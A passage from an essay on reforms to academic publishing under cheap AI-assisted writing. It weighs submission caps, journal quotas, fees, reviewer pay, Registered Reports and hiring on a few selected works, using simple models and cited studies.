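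A better test would follow the people who used to submit three or more papers a month. If the cap works, they should submit fewer and better papers, their co-authors should not submit the rest for them, and moderators should get through other people's papers faster. The test would also check whether the missing papers turn up on other preprint servers.

Even if the cap passes this test, it probably does little to discourage shortcuts. It still lets someone submit two papers a month, or 24 a year. A researcher who uses AI and skips the checks might write 30 papers in 60 weeks, as in the earlier example. The cap would keep out only about two of them, so her gain from the shortcut would hardly change. The cap is also easy to evade because it applies only to the person who submits the paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects co-authors in large collaborations to take turns submitting.

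Avasthi (2026) objects that paper mills can take turns in the same way, while the cap slows good research. Avasthi's examples are a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work, a student posting thesis chapters, and anyone facing a conference deadline. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so authors may hold back a null result or an unusual idea that a moderator might turn down. More fundamentally, Avasthi thinks arXiv has tied the pace of science to the hours its volunteers can spare. The alternative would be to moderate with software and favour papers that come with their data, code and a record of how the authors used AI.

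The objection is strongest for people who work alone. A laboratory with three papers can have two people submit them. A student with five single-author chapters has to spread them over three calendar months, which matters if a hiring committee meets in the second month. For most other researchers, the delay seems short compared with the months journals take. Avasthi is right that checking data and code would target weak papers more precisely, but arXiv would first have to build a system to do that, and moderators need some relief in the meantime.

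### Stricter limits at journals

Some journals have set much lower limits. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, gives several examples.

| Journal | Limit for each author |
|---|---|
| *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* | Three submissions a year from January 2027, with at most two rejections without review |
| *The Accounting Review* | Eight new submissions in any 24 months |
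| *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* | An annual quota, with a formula for co-authored papers |

A limit of three submissions a year per researcher can change the incentives a lot. If a paper takes two weeks to write and ten weeks to check, a careful researcher can finish four papers a year, while one who skips the checks can finish 26. When both can submit only three, the careless researcher gets no extra submissions from skipping the checks. But she can still send her other 23 papers to journals without a limit, so a quota at a single journal has less effect than this comparison suggests.

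Lawford argues that a quota also improves the papers reviewers see, because authors have to choose their best. Authors do seem to know which of their own papers are better. Their rankings of their submissions to the machine-learning conference ICML predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. However, authors are bad at predicting whether a journal or conference will accept a paper. In one survey at a computer science conference, the median author gave her paper a 70% chance of acceptance when the acceptance rate was about 25%.

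In Lawford's simplest case, the value of each manuscript is a random number between 0 and 1. If an author has M manuscripts and may submit K of them, the average value of those she submits is

1 − (K + 1) ÷ (2(M + 1))

If manuscript quality is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, the expected average quality of an author's submissions is 0.50 when she submits everything. If a quota limits her to her best two, the average rises to 0.70 when she has four manuscripts and 0.86 when she has ten. AI could therefore improve the average submission under a quota just by giving authors more manuscripts to choose from.

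The calculation depends on authors ranking their papers by scientific value. An early-career researcher who needs a job will probably choose the papers most likely to help her get one. If reviewers can't see which checks she skipped, her most striking result may well be a false positive, and the quota would lead her to submit it first. Citations don't rule this out, because people also cite striking results that turn out to be wrong.

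Quotas that count every listed author can also affect students through their advisers. If the limit is three submissions a year, a professor who has used hers up can't be a co-author on a fourth, so a student may have to wait until January, choose another journal or leave the professor's name off. Lawford warns that counting a paper in full against every co-author could discourage collaboration. If the journal counts only the submitting author, co-authors can take turns submitting, as they can on arXiv.

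### Submission fees

Journals can also charge for each submission, as some economics journals have long done. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, found that 113 of 500 leading economics journals charge a fee, including 68% of the top 50 but only 2% of the bottom 50. The median fee is $143. Of the 500 journals, 88 offer waivers to authors in low-income countries and 18 have a student rate.

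In Fourie's model, an author pays the fee if trying this journal is worth at least that much more to her than going straight to the next one. The journal then receives fewer papers, but an author who stays away may submit elsewhere, which moves the reviewing to a lower-ranked journal. If there are five journals and all of them reject a paper, it goes through an average of 1.94 submissions when half of authors try again after each rejection, and five when everyone does. A fee saves reviewers' time only if it persuades some authors to give up sooner or to choose a journal that uses fewer reviewers.

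Fees discourage shortcuts only indirectly, because they depend on how many papers an author submits, not on whether she checked them. Suppose the 3 points from a shortcut in the ten-researcher game come from three extra papers worth 1 point each. The fee would have to be about 0.83 points per paper to cancel the author's net gain of 2.5 points. A careful author would then lose 83% of each paper's value too.

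The same fee also deters some authors more than others. In one version of Lawford's model, every author has eight manuscripts and the journal wants an average of two from each. The fee is twice as burdensome for half of the authors as for the other half, perhaps because they have no grant. The fee that produces the right total leads the richer half to submit four papers each and the poorer half to submit none. A quota of two would treat everyone alike, and the average value of the submitted papers would be 0.83, compared with 0.75 under the fee. If the fee were equally burdensome for all authors, it would work better than the quota, because someone with five excellent papers could submit all five.

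Fee waivers can help, but a student rate doesn't cover a postdoc without a grant. Fourie notes that deferring payment can help authors who lack cash now, whereas a later refund can't. Charging only for accepted papers would also help them, but then submitting a weak paper would be free.

### Atasu's fees, reviewer pay and separate track

Atasu's working paper *AI and Publication Commons* combines fees with payments to reviewers. In the model, AI-assisted submissions overload a leading journal's reviewers, whose mistakes make publication there less valuable. The remedy depends on whether the editor can tell which authors used AI.

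If she can, she charges every author for submitting, charges more for using AI, and pays reviewers. Atasu finds that this combination can achieve the "first best", the best result the journal could get if it controlled everyone's choices. The fees make authors pay for the burden they put on reviewers, and the payments to reviewers make reviewing worthwhile.

Fourie's formula gives a rough estimate of what reviewers might earn. If a journal passes all its fees on to reviewers, the payment per report is the fee divided by the average number of reports per submission. With a fee of $143, half of submissions sent out for review and three reports on each of those, reviewers would earn about $95 per report, or $19 an hour if a report takes five hours. Only ten of the 500 economics journals report paying reviewers in any form, and it is unclear how much more reviewing such a payment would bring.

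Atasu proposes a separate track for AI-assisted papers when the editor can't tell who used AI. Authors choose between the tracks themselves. Publication in the ordinary track is worth more to some of them, while others prefer a less accurate review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that acceptance is worth 10 points in the ordinary track and 6 in the AI track. An author with a weak AI-assisted paper has a 10% chance of acceptance in the ordinary track and a 30% chance in the AI track, where reviewers make more mistakes. Her expected gain is 1 point in the ordinary track and 1.8 in the AI track, so she chooses the AI track. An author who wrote a strong paper without AI has a 60% chance in the ordinary track and a 50% chance in the AI track. Her expected gains are 6 points and 3 points, so she chooses the ordinary track.

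In this example, though, the choice of track depends on whether the paper is strong. An author with a strong AI-assisted paper would also prefer the ordinary track and would have a reason to hide her use of AI. As models improve, more AI-assisted papers will probably be strong, and it will get harder to keep the tracks separate.

The proposal also sorts papers by whether AI was used, not by whether the work was checked. A chemist who had a model correct her English and then compared every sentence with her draft would have to pay the extra fee or accept the less prestigious track, while a psychologist who picked one of 50 analyses without AI would do neither. In machine learning, where Leysen and colleagues found no authors who claimed to have worked without AI, nearly everyone would pay the AI charge, so it would work like an ordinary submission fee.

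Achim cites a related model by Lopez-Lira and Seyfi in which well-chosen fees prevent the losses from an AI-driven rise in submissions. These results come from models, but journals that raise their fees could test them by tracking where the papers they no longer receive end up.

### Paying with money or with reviews

Computer science conferences have begun to charge as well. *The Price of Peer Review?* (Zachariah, 2025) describes the fee of $100 per paper set by IJCAI-ECAI 2026, an AI conference. The organisers waive the fee for a paper if none of its authors appears on any other submission. A doctoral student with a single paper loses the waiver if her adviser is on someone else's paper, so the rule helps newcomers less than it seems to. Zachariah also questions the flat rate. A well-funded laboratory can easily afford $100, while a student in a country with low stipends might have to pay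 a large part of a month's income.

A conference can instead require authors to review. This fits Elinor Ostrom's principle that people should contribute in proportion to what they take. If each paper needs three reports, its authors would together write three. At five hours per report, that is 15 hours of work, a bigger burden than paying $100 for anyone whose time is worth more than about $7 an hour. It is also harder for a rich laboratory to avoid the work by paying, although a professor can pass the reviews on to her students.

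People who are required to review can most easily evade the duty by having a model write the report. The requirement would then produce more reports but no more checking, and authors who know that reviews are superficial have less reason to hold back weak papers. Organisers could penalise reviewers whose reports are empty or wrong, but somebody would have to read the reports closely enough to identify them. Doctoral students may also need training before their reviews are useful, and experienced reviewers don't have time to train them.

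Adding capacity may not shorten the queue either. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) models journals that use AI for routine checks and to screen out flawed papers. This relieves reviewers only if it saves them more time than the additional submissions take up. Screening for errors does not stop papers that are sound but unremarkable. If screening saves 100 hours but 30 more such papers arrive, each needing five hours, reviewers have 50 hours more work than before.

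### Registered Reports

Fees and quotas affect how many papers an author submits, while a Registered Report reduces what she gains from choosing which results to report. She sends the journal her question, methods and planned analysis before she collects any data. If reviewers approve the plan, the editor promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided she follows the plan and interprets them sensibly. She then gains no extra publication by trying 50 analyses to find a significant result. She may still want an exciting finding, but her job contract no longer depends on one.

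The format suits replications well, since a student knows before recruiting participants that a journal will publish the result. It also avoids a problem in Tiokhin and colleagues' model, where rewards for negative results encouraged tiny studies, because reviewers can reject a plan if the sample is too small.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers, which suggests that the format lets many more negative results into the research record. The comparison was not randomised, however, so part of the gap could arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they already doubt.

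A dishonest author can get around the rules of a registered report by analysing her data first and then submitting a "plan" that she knows will succeed. This is especially easy with public datasets, and an AI model can write a convincing plan in minutes. Journals can ask for proof of when she collected or downloaded the data, but this proves little if anyone can download the dataset. Registered reports also don't suit mathematical proofs, or exploratory work in which each step depends on what the last one found.

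The main difficulty for early-career researchers is the wait for approval. If approval takes four months, a postdoc on a two-year contract has used a sixth of it before she can start that study. In return, she avoids the risk of a null result that nobody will publish. That trade looks good for a first-year student but much worse for a postdoc with eight months left. Universities could improve it by counting approved plans when they hire.

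### Hiring on a few selected works

All of these rules leave employers free to reward whatever they like. In *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform*, Trueblood et al. (2025) warn that the need to establish credentials can push researchers to maximise publication metrics. If hiring committees considered only a candidate's three best works, a fourth paper would help her only if it replaced one of the three. This would directly lower g for every journal at once.

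Funders have tried similar limits. In 2010 the German Research Foundation restricted applicants to five publications on their CVs. The effect of such a limit on shortcuts is hard to measure, because applicants also apply for jobs at universities that may still count papers.

A limit does not remove the advantage of writing many papers. Suppose a careful candidate has three papers, a careless one has twelve, and each paper has a 10% chance of a striking result. The careful candidate has a 27% chance of having at least one striking paper to show the committee, compared with 72% for the careless one. If the committee only looks at how exciting the results are, candidates compete on their luckiest paper instead of their number of papers, much like the labs in Smaldino and McElreath's model.

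The committee therefore has to read the three works and examine how the candidate reached her results. It could ask for the data and code, rerun the analysis and question her about her choices. A candidate who had tried 50 analyses and reported one would be more likely to be caught, so her expected penalty would rise while the gain from extra papers fell. AI agents can already do much of the rerunning when the data are available.

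If every committee member read three papers from each of 200 applicants, at an hour per paper, each member would need 600 hours. Reading the work of ten shortlisted candidates would take a feasible 30 hours, but the committee would first have to choose those ten. If it did this by counting papers or looking for famous journals, the old incentives would return at the stage where most early-career researchers are eliminated. Removing full publication lists from the first round would prevent the counting, but committees might then rely more on the reputation of a candidate's university or adviser.

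A large university could test the reform by randomly assigning some of its searches to the new procedure and running the rest as usual. It could later compare how well the two groups of hires' work replicated. The trial would show whether committees choose more careful researchers, but not much about whether candidates become more careful, because they apply to many universities and have to prepare for the ones that still count papers. As with replication in Everett and Earp's paper, a department that changes first and its students get only part of the benefit.
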